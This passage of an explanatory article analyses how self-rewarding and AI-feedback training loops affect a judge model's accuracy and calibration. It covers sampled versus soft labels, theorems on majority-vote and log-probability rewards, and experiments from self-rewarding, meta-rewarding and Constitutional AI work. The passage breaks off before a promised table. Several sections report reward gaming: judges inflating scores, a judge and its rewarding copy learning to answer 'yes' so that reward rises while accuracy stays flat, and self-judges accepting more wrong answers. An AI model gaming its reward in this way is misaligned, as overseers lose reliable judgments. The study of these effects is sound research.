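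The loop could instead run the judge once and use whatever verdict comes out as the label. This gives A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. The average label is 0.7, so the average push is zero, just as with soft labels. Any single label, however, is 0 or 1. If the model fits one such label per comparison, it ends up certain of A in about 700 comparisons and certain of B in about 300. The draw has no connection with which answer is really better, so the share of right verdicts is

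$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58.$$

The model is now 100% confident and 58% accurate, a gap of 42 points.

| Label | Final confidence | Share right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 100% | 70% | 30 points | 0.30 |
| Sampled | 100% | 58% | 42 points | 0.42 |

Sampled labels do more damage than hard ones, even though sampling doesn't push the model in any systematic direction. Hard labels keep the model's best guess, but sampling replaces it with a worse one in 30% of cases, and training then makes the model certain of the worse guess.

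### Why more samples only delay the end

Drawing more labels per comparison makes the change in any one round smaller. Suppose the loop draws $n$ verdicts, sets $p$ to the share that favoured A, and repeats the process from the new $p$. Crutchfield and Whalen's *Structural Drift* (2010) studies chains of learners of this kind using the mathematics of genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a finite population. The change in $p$ per round has mean zero and variance $p(1-p)/n$. The process stops only when $p$ reaches 0 or 1, because all later verdicts are then the same.

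Since the average of $p$ never changes, 70% of the comparisons must end at 1 and 30% at 0. The final accuracy is therefore 58% for any finite $n$, and a larger $n$ only delays it. The formulas that Crutchfield and Whalen take from population genetics give the waiting time. With 20 labels per comparison, a verdict that starts at 70% for A takes an average of about 21 rounds to become fixed if it ends on A, and about 33 if it ends on B. Both times grow in proportion to $n$, so with 1,000 labels they exceed 1,000 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) covers the same coin process and derives upper and lower bounds on the chance that a parameter still exceeds a given threshold after a given number of rounds.

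With infinitely many labels, the share for A is exactly $p$ and each round reproduces the last, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out for recursive training in general. A soft label therefore equals the average of infinitely many sampled labels.

Taking a majority vote of several sampled verdicts moves the outcome towards that of hard labels instead. With three votes, the majority favours A in 78% of comparisons and the final accuracy is 61%; with 15 votes, these figures are 95% and 68%. Averaging three scores per answer, as Yuan and colleagues do, should have a similar effect. More votes preserve more of the verdicts' accuracy, but confidence goes to 100% in both cases.

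### What carries over to a language model

The zero average push is not special to coins. For a language model with parameters $\theta$, let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of writing $y$. If we train on exact samples from the model itself, the expected gradient at the current parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

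*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) concludes from this that self-training need not sharpen a model, that is, concentrate its probability on what it already favours. It attributes the sharpening in its own experiments mostly to fitting each sampled answer twice, and the rest to truncated sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens. Under a common truncation setting, the sampler always picks a token that has a probability of 95% or more, so sampled labels become hard labels where the model is already most confident.

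A loop built on DPO involves two probabilities. The judge reports 70% for A, but the probability implied by the DPO formula starts at 50%, because the policy is still a copy of its reference. Training on a soft label of 0.7 raises the implied probability to 70%, which is a score difference of $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the policy's odds of writing A over B by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. If the loop then makes the updated policy the reference for the next round, the implied probability returns to 50% and the same label multiplies the odds by 4,800 again. So soft labels don't push the judge to become more certain, but they let the policy concentrate further each round. The judge's reported confidence changes only because the judge and policy share weights.

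### The majority-vote theorem

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out how fast this concentration happens under one popular reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer against a known solution. Unsupervised RLVR has no known solutions, so it often relies on an intrinsic reward, computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence. Under the reward they analyze, the model answers a question $N$ times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it does not.

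Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy moves away from its reference. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every response with the majority answer has reward 1 and gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while every other response keeps a factor of 1. If $p$ is the total probability of responses with the majority answer, its odds therefore change as

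$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The next round uses the current policy as its new reference and multiplies the odds again. With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at 70% has odds of 2.33. Over three rounds, the odds rise to 6.34, 17.2 and 46.9, which correspond to probabilities of 86.4%, 94.5% and 97.9%. With $\beta=0.1$, each round multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a single round raises the probability from 70% to 99.998%.

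The theorem extends this to indefinitely many rounds. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes some minimum progress, but not that the majority answer is correct. Under these assumptions, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. The total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is $e^{-1/\beta}$ if each round reaches its optimum. The limiting policy is the original policy restricted to responses that give the majority answer.

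In practice, each round of training moves only part of the way toward $p^*$, since it usually takes a single gradient step before sampling new answers. He and colleagues write this as $p_{\text{new}}=p+\eta\,(p^*-p)$, with a step efficiency $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If $\eta=0.1$, the first round in the example takes 70% to 71.6% instead of 86.4%. The three-round figures are therefore an upper limit on the speed of the drift. The paper's default training runs also omit the penalty, so the number and size of the steps, rather than $\beta$, limit the drift in those runs.

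The direction of the change matches the theorem well. He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem had between 7% and 15% of the probability. The same answer remained the most common throughout, and after 50 steps it had between 98.5% and 99.8%, although the model had received no new evidence for it.

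Assuming a stable majority is less safe with few samples, and the researchers normally used eight. If a model choosing between two verdicts gives one of them 70% of the time, that verdict loses a vote of eight about 6% of the time and ties about 14% of the time. A verdict given 55% of the time loses or ties much more often. In close comparisons, the first few votes therefore act partly like sampled labels, and an unlucky start can lock in the less likely verdict.

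These results cover answers to mathematics problems, and He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. But the algebra applies if we treat the verdict "A is better" as the answer and reward the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts. On our 1,000 comparisons, confidence would rise to 97.9% in three full rounds, while accuracy would stay at 70%.

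### When the reward is the model's own probability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a more cheerful conclusion from similar mathematics. In their version of the loop, the model samples two responses to each prompt and scores each one by its own log-probability,

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at round $t$. A DPO-style step then fits the difference between the two scores. Unlike the loop of Yuan and colleagues, this one has no judging prompt, and a response scores well simply because the model was likely to write it.

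Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives the old distribution raised to a power:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

For a two-way verdict at $\beta=1$, each round squares the odds. The table compares this with majority voting on the same 70% verdict, assuming each round reaches its optimum.

| Round | Majority-vote reward | Log-probability reward | Share right |
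|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 84.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 96.7% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 99.9% | 70% |

The central quantity in the paper is the policy condition number, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],\qquad y_t^*(x)=\arg\max_y \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

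It equals 1 for a model that always gives the same response to a prompt, and it grows as the model spreads its probability more thinly across responses. It can be very large for long responses. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large. "Failure" means that the trained model still gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, any algorithm with $n$ samples fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

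$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Halving this share takes four times as many samples.

For $T$ rounds they prove an upper bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely response no more than $1-\delta$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad\text{with}\quad u=c^{-1/2}\quad\text{and}\quad v_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

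Here $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, that the top response has over the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the top response ever has. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The starting model affects the bound through $\kappa_0$ in the term $v_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues attribute to this the success of repeated self-rewarding from a weak starting model, where a single round would fail.

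The fading is a weaker result than it looks. The definition of $c$ covers every prompt and every round, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term $v_T$ is therefore never larger than the constant term $u$, and running the loop indefinitely cuts the bound by at most half compared with a single round. A diffuse starting model still weakens the guarantee through its effect on $c$. The proofs cover a finite set of models and a simple linear family, and the researchers leave full transformers as an open problem.

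The theorem also has a more basic limit. Fu and colleagues call $y_t^*$ the "optimal" response, but it is only the response that the model itself finds most likely, so the bound concerns how concentrated the model's probability is. A model that puts 99.9% on a wrong answer to every prompt satisfies it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this for the early rounds, which are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". But in the second stage, which they call efficient learning, the reward is still the model's own log-probability, and neither stage adds information about readers or facts.

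### Where the two results agree

One paper presents its theorem as a limit on self-training and the other as an explanation of its success, but both theorems describe nearly the same process, in which training shifts probability toward what the model already favoured. The end result is exactly the same when the most common answer is also the answer in the single most likely response. This is always true of a one-token verdict with two options, unless the sampled votes happen to favour the less likely option.

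Majority voting and the log-probability reward can favour different answers when responses are longer, because many texts can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 through three different solutions, each with a probability of 20%, and the answer 15 through one solution with a probability of 40%. Majority voting favours 12, by 60 to 40, and training on it converges on a policy that produces the three solutions equally often. The log-probability reward favours the most likely single text, so training on it converges on 15. The same could happen with a judge that reasons before its verdict, if it has one stock argument for B and several different arguments for A that are each less likely but more likely in total.

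Response length also changes the speed of sharpening. He and colleagues analyse a version of the log-probability reward that is divided by the number of tokens, $|y|$, which makes the exponent $1+1/(\beta|y|)$. At the same $\beta$, a 100-token response therefore sharpens far more slowly than a one-token verdict, for which the formula matches that of Fu and colleagues.

The two rewards also produce different kinds of calibration error. One raises the distribution to a power, which temperature scaling can reverse. If one round doubles every log-odds, dividing them by 2 restores the original probabilities exactly. Majority voting instead adds the same amount to the log-odds of every favoured verdict. At $\beta=1$, one round takes a 55% verdict to 77% and a 95% verdict to 98%. Undoing this would take a temperature of about 6 for the first and 1.3 for the second, so no single temperature works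 for both. The verdicts keep their order, however, so a more flexible correction could still recover the original probabilities. Once every verdict has reached 100%, the order is lost too, and no relabelling of the confidences can restore it.

### Why sharpening can still help

If self-training only amplifies what a model already favours, the improvements that researchers report from it need an explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a model's outputs cannot create information that the model did not contain. But self-training can make information the model already has easier to use. A model may recognise a good response much more reliably than it can write one, and training can close some of that gap.

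The theory makes this precise for the log-probability reward. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most likely response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Sampling many responses and keeping the most likely one approximates this, but takes a lot of compute. Training on the responses kept this way moves that compute from every future use of the model into one round of training. A model counts as sharpened if, for all but a small share $\epsilon$ of prompts, it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on its most likely responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to sharpen a model grows with the starting model's "coverage coefficient", the same average that Fu and colleagues later call the policy condition number.

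This helps only if likely responses are good ones. Huang and colleagues call that a tacit assumption and provide some evidence for it. On six tasks with seven models, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. For Phi-3.5-Mini on competition mathematics, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. These questions have checkable answers, and it's an open question whether readers prefer the most likely essay or piece of advice.

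In the 70% example, training improves accuracy but worsens calibration. Before training, a verdict sampled from the model is right 58% of the time, because the model sometimes outputs B even though it gives A a higher probability. After sharpening, it always outputs A and is right 70% of the time. The accuracy of sampled verdicts rises by 12 points, but the model's preferred verdict was already right 70% of the time. Meanwhile, its confidence has risen from a well-calibrated 70% to 100%. If A had been better in only 40% of the comparisons, the same training would have lowered the accuracy of sampled verdicts from 46% to 40%.

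A bare two-way verdict contains little hidden knowledge to extract. The likelier option always has at least half the probability, so the condition number never exceeds 2, and the token probabilities show which option is likelier. Sharpening the verdict achieves no more than reading off that option. The policy can improve much more. If one in four of its answers is good and the judge can usually pick out the good one, training on the judge's choices makes good answers more common. This transfers the judge's knowledge to the policy but gives the judge no information about how often its choices are right.

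### What shared weights change

The data-processing inequality limits the total information a model can contain, but self-training could still correct individual mistakes, because the model's verdicts on other comparisons may contain evidence about the one it got wrong. The three labelling rules excluded this possibility by giving each comparison its own probability.

A judge compares three answers to one prompt and gives A an 80% chance of being better than B, B an 80% chance of being better than C, but A only a 60% chance of being better than C. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two verdicts imply 94% for A over C, so DPO cannot fit all three. With equally weighted soft labels, the best fit is about 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. Training has changed all three probabilities without any outside information, by combining the judge's separate verdicts. The combined figures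 may well be better than the originals if the judge's errors on the three pairs are partly independent, but if all three verdicts come from the same preference for long answers, combining them does not remove that error.

Experimental evidence also suggests that training on one item can improve performance on another. He et al. first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, each in a separate run, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 runs the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the problem being trained, then, the outcome fits the no-information argument well.

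They then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on two other problems. Training reinforced wrong answers to the six, yet the answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. This is less surprising given that the same two problems had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so it already tended to give its correct solutions to them the highest reward. Training on any problem seems to have sharpened the model in general, which helps wherever the favoured solution is correct.

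A broader test supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues selected 32 training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and received more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on every training problem, but scores on two sets of competition problems still improved. The test used a single small model, and the researchers suggest that such a small training set changes the policy too little to do general damage.

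Spillover of this kind can raise accuracy, but confidence also rises, on the training items and probably on others. A judge whose confidence has gone from 70% to 98% would need to become 28 points more accurate to stay calibrated, and nothing in an intrinsic reward links the two increases.

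## Did the judge improve in the self-rewarding experiments?

Yuan and colleagues reported that a model trained on its own preference judgments got better at both judging and writing responses. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive, and several later experiments use the same method. The evidence that judging improved is more limited than the evidence for writing, and nearly all of it concerns the accuracy of the model's judgments rather than its confidence in them.

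### The founding experiment

The experiment started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model, and two small datasets from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. The first dataset had 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers and trained the model to follow instructions.

The second set taught the model to judge answers. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores, so the researchers asked a model trained only on the first set to write a short justification for each answer and give it up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They kept these judgments only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also removed some judgments with the most common score, 4, which left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

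Training on both sets produced the first model, M1. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts, and M1 wrote and scored four answers to each. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless those scores were equal. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2, which generated the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

The policy improved in every round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.94% of these comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues ran a further round, which reached 22.97%, and they expected the gains to stop soon. Some of the improvement may come from length, since the average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3. These win rates measure the policy, which can improve even if the judge doesn't.

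### What the judge's scores show

The researchers tested the judge separately, on human-written Open Assistant answers that they had kept out of training.

| Measure | Before judging data | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
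| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge's scores rank in the same order as people did. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ also compare two rankings, and both equal 1 when the rankings match. The first four rows therefore measure discrimination.

Most of the gain in pairwise accuracy came before self-training began. The judging examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0. The rank correlations improved more during self-training. Spearman's correlation, for example, rose by 0.026 with the judging examples and by 0.070 over the two rounds.

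The test set was small, with 541 answers. At an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, that is about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs. With that many pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is almost 2 points, so a 3-point gain is suggestive at best. The rise in fully correct rankings from M1 to M3 amounts to two or three prompts. The wording of the judging prompt had a much larger effect. Before training on the judging data, the model had a pairwise accuracy of 65.1% with the prompt the researchers chose and 26.6% with an alternative five-point prompt.

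Pairwise accuracy also probably makes the judge look more decisive than it was. If no scores tie, Kendall's τ for a prompt is twice its pairwise accuracy minus one, so M3's accuracy of 81.7% should give a τ of about 0.63, but its τ was 0.324. The most likely explanation is that the judge often gave two answers the same score and that pairwise accuracy leaves those pairs out.

The last row is the closest to a calibration test, because it compares a particular score with human rankings. When M3 gave an answer 5 out of 5, people had ranked that answer first 43.2% of the time. But about 35% of all the answers (one in 2.85) were ranked first, so a perfect score raised the chance by only 8 percentage points. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since a 5 isn't a probability and several answers to the same prompt can earn a 5. A proper test would need a probability for each pair of answers, perhaps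 derived from the difference between their scores.

### How the recipe removes doubt

Dropping ties removes a prompt only when all its answers have exactly the same average score. Suppose four answers are equally good and each scoring is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5. After three scorings per answer, all four averages are equal only 4% of the time. The other 96% of prompts each produce a winner and a loser, and DPO trains toward a probability of 1 that the winner is better, when the right probability is 50%. With a single scoring per answer, 12.5% of such prompts would tie and be dropped, so averaging produces more false winners in this case.

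Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers usually selects the pair with the largest real difference in quality, which makes the label more likely to be right, but it also selects for lucky and unlucky scores. Training mostly excludes closer comparisons, where a judge might reasonably report 60% confidence.

The real judge tied far more often than the coin-flip judge would. The share of prompts that produced a pair fell from roughly 79% of about 5,000 in the first round to 46% of about 15,000 in the second. If ties explain most of the loss, M2 gave all four of its answers the same score on about half of the prompts. This fall may be particular to that experiment, since *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) repeats the recipe with Mistral-7B and gets between 3,588 and 3,696 pairs from 5,000 prompts in each of three rounds.

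A tie is the clearest sign of doubt that this judge can give, and none of the ties reach the training data.

### What tied the loop to human judgment

The loop relied heavily on the human-filtered judging examples. Without them, the model sometimes failed to give a score in the right format, its scores typically converged to 4, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The policy still improved, but it performed far worse than the one trained with the judging examples.

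The filter checked only whether the scores put the answers in the same order as people did, so a judgment of 5 against 1 passed as easily as one of 4 against 3. The examples therefore trained the judge to match human rankings but did not constrain the size of its scores. They also came only from cases the earlier model had ranked correctly, so they taught the judge little about when it was likely to be wrong.

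The training loop used no new human labels after M1, but it did use outside judgments from Claude 2, another company's model. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with the previous ones on 253 prompts, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop. This check may have limited the damage any one round could do.

The loop also never trained the judge directly, because its preference pairs contained answers rather than judgments. Any change in the judge therefore came through the shared weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions, which is plausible but untested. The recipe has also done worse on 7B models, and a later method called CREAM tries to correct this.

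### Training the judge on its own judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgments and picks the better one. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on the same human-filtered judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. To limit growth in answer length, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

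To train the judge, the researchers selected, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied the most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranked them. The best and worst judgments became a DPO pair. This procedure finds the answers the judge is least sure about, but it trains the judge to prefer one of its conflicting judgments without any outside evidence about which is right. The researchers trained the judge this way in the first two rounds and trained only on answers in the last two.

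The policy's win rate on a version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that corrects for length rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding under the same length control. The judge's agreement with human rankings on Open Assistant did not keep rising.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% |
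| 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The self-rewarding column comes closest to repeating the original judge test, and agreement there ended slightly below where it began. Spearman's correlation also fell, from 0.321 to 0.283. The model was smaller and the recipe slightly different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the loop does not reliably improve judging. With the meta-judge, agreement peaked in round two and then returned to its starting level. Wu and colleagues suggest it fell because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test.

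The judge's scores drifted upwards. When the meta-judge compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. These choices trained the judge to give higher scores. After two rounds, its average score on a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, so better answers cannot explain the rise. The judge also started giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to give whole numbers. These finer scores helped it separate answers near the top of the scale, but a difference of 0.2 no longer meant the same thing as before training.

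Position bias grew as well, although Wu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and weighted the results to correct for it. The meta-judge's measured preference for the first position rose from 44% to 68% overall, and from 48% to 88% when the two judgments gave the same score. They blame this bias for the lack of further improvement in round three.

### Later measurements of the judge

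A similar pattern appears in mathematics, where the judge compares steps of a solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 7B and 72B models to judge, using examples that two outside models had checked. This raised the 7B model's accuracy on 500 test comparisons from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-training it was 92.2%. The 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% and was also 95.6% after self-training. The researchers describe a small fall and recovery during self-training, but each change involves only one to six comparisons.

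Direct training on self-assigned rewards can improve a judge by more than this. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether answers met written criteria, while a copy of the same model scored the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4. That score was the only reward, and the copy received the judge's new weights after every step. With Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on a set of difficult, human-verified criteria rose from 60.8% to 73.7% by about step 130. Accuracy on RubricBench, which tests preferences between pairs of answers, rose from 76.0% to 79.1%.

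Longer training made the judge worse on other measures, even though its accuracy on the difficult criteria had risen to 75.9% by step 200. By then, its accuracy on the full set of criteria had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%, and its RubricBench score had slipped to 77.8%. The copy's scores had also moved away from the human-verified scores after about step 130. This measure is closer to calibration than the others because it depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Liu and colleagues could see the change only because they had verified answers for 100 prompts, which they used to decide when to stop training. Two other models showed smaller declines or none on most tests.

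The format of the reward also mattered. In one version, the copy answered "yes" or "no" to each question about the judge's reasoning, the same words the judge used for its verdicts. Both the judge and the copy that rewarded it learned to answer "yes" more often, and the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports steadier progress for a judge of answers about images, which gained an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. Other figures that look like accuracy measure only how well the model agrees with itself. In *SERL* (2025), the judge reaches 80% "accuracy" against a ranking built from the model's own comparisons.

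*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the worst result, though its model judged whether mathematics answers were correct, not which answers were preferable. A Qwen3-4B model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Its discrimination, measured as the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, fell from 0.313 to 0.059.

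The answers seem to have changed more than the judge did. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. The setup also left unusual room for error because the answer format suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason, about 84% of its answers were correct at the start, and the acceptance rate ended only 8.6 percentage points above their accuracy.

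### Why accuracy cannot stand in for calibration

These experiments suggest that a judge can become more accurate while training on its own verdicts, but the improvement is often small and can reverse. Calibration may not track accuracy. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a judge, trained outside any self-judging loop, whose pairwise accuracy levelled off by step 20 while its calibration kept changing. The judge's developers therefore used a distance between probability distributions, rather than accuracy, to choose which version to keep.

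Wu and colleagues' setup could have been used to test the judge's calibration directly. With eleven scores for each of two answers, A and B, there are 121 pairs of scores to compare. The share in which A scores higher, counting ties as half, could serve as the judge's confidence that A is better. Comparing that confidence with human verdicts on the same answers would give an ECE and a Brier score for each round. The answers would have to be the model's own, not the human-written ones from Open Assistant.

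Wu and colleagues had no human labels for answers written by the starting model, so they used GPT-4's verdicts. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders, the judge agreed with it 51.5% of the time before the loop and 57.4% after four rounds, not far above chance. Agreement was higher on pairs made up of the answers each judge rated best and worst out of seven, which is how the judge makes training data. Excluding ties, it rose from 73.5% before the loop to 79.3% after round four, but each judge chose different pairs, and later judges may have chosen easier ones. If GPT-4's verdicts are correct, about one in five of the final judge's untied pairs had the wrong winner, and DPO would have trained on all of them with a target of 1. Wu and colleagues don't report how confident the judge was in those verdicts.

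## How have constitutional and AI-feedback pipelines handled the judge's uncertainty?

The self-rewarding experiments discarded the judge's confidence and trained only on winners and losers. An earlier method, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), kept that confidence. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness, researchers at Anthropic had a language model compare answers according to a "constitution", a short list of written principles. They also checked the calibration of the resulting labels and tried several ways of turning the judge's probabilities into training targets.

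### From two token probabilities to a training target

The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites its answers. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. Preference judgments are first used in the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning.

The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model then sees the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One of the principles asks, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and tells the model to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The feedback model does not have to write anything. The software reads the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the next output and normalises them:

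$$q=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}.$$

If the feedback model gives "(A)" 45%, "(B)" 15% and other continuations the remaining 40%, then $q$ is 75%. This is the soft label for the reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. Under Bradley-Terry, a 75% label corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Reinforcement learning then trains the first-stage model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

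The feedback model labelled 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one per prompt. The preference model also trained on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people.

For each harmlessness comparison, the software drew one of 16 principles at random. Bai and colleagues call this ensembling, though each comparison uses only one principle. The preference model does the averaging as it trains on many similar pairs. If the judge gives one kind of answer a 90% probability of being better under one principle and 50% under another, and both principles come up equally often, the preference model learns something close to 70%. That figure combines doubt about which answer is better under a principle with disagreement between the principles. The preference model behaved notably more robustly with all 16 principles than with one.

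### Soft labels worked better than hard ones

Bai and colleagues compared the judge's probabilities with the correct verdicts on a set of questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They found the probabilities of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, "reasonably well-calibrated", but they give only a plot and no ECE. The result fits what Kadavath and colleagues had found for large pretrained models choosing between lettered options, since the feedback model was also a pretrained model.

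The researchers ranked the answers in this test themselves, so the plot shows agreement with a few people at one company, which may not match agreement with users. The test also used different pairs from those the feedback model labelled for training, and the model's calibration could have been worse on the training pairs.

Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. Their explanation is reasonable, but they list soft labels among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to help and report no win rates for the comparison. Soft labels would also help even if the probabilities were poorly calibrated, because they train toward smaller score differences than hard labels do, so pushing an answer to an extreme earns less reward during reinforcement learning.

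### What written reasoning did to the probabilities

In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made larger models considerably more accurate on the test questions, but it left their probabilities poorly calibrated. The model had usually stated its preferred answer in its reasoning, so it then gave that answer a probability close to 100%.

In this version, the researchers also switched the feedback model to an assistant trained with RLHF on human judgments of helpfulness, because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. RLHF alone tends to make models overconfident, so the reasoning may not account for all of the change.

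Averaging over several lines of reasoning can recover a more useful probability. Bai and colleagues averaged over five samples when they tested the judge's accuracy, and this helped a little. For the training labels it would have meant generating more than 900,000 pieces of reasoning instead of about 183,000. They chose a cheaper remedy and clamped the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range:

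$$c(p)=\min\bigl(\max(p,\,0.4),\,0.6\bigr).$$

In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", clamping the judge's probabilities to between 20 and 80% slightly improved the results. Clamping them to between 40 and 60% improved the results further, and the main experiments used this range. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The final model, trained on clamped labels from a judge that reasoned before answering, seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels produced without reasoning.

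### Why clamping does not restore calibration

Clamping limits how confident a label can be. The preference model needs a score difference of 6.9 to match a verdict of 99.9%, and only 0.41 to match a label of 60%. But clamping also gives the same label to verdicts that should have different ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 verdicts from a judge that reasons first, 600 are easy cases, where the judge reports 99.9% and is right 90% of the time. The other 400 are hard cases, where it reports 97% and is right 60% of the time. The table compares the raw probabilities, clamped probabilities, and probabilities relabelled to match each group's true accuracy.

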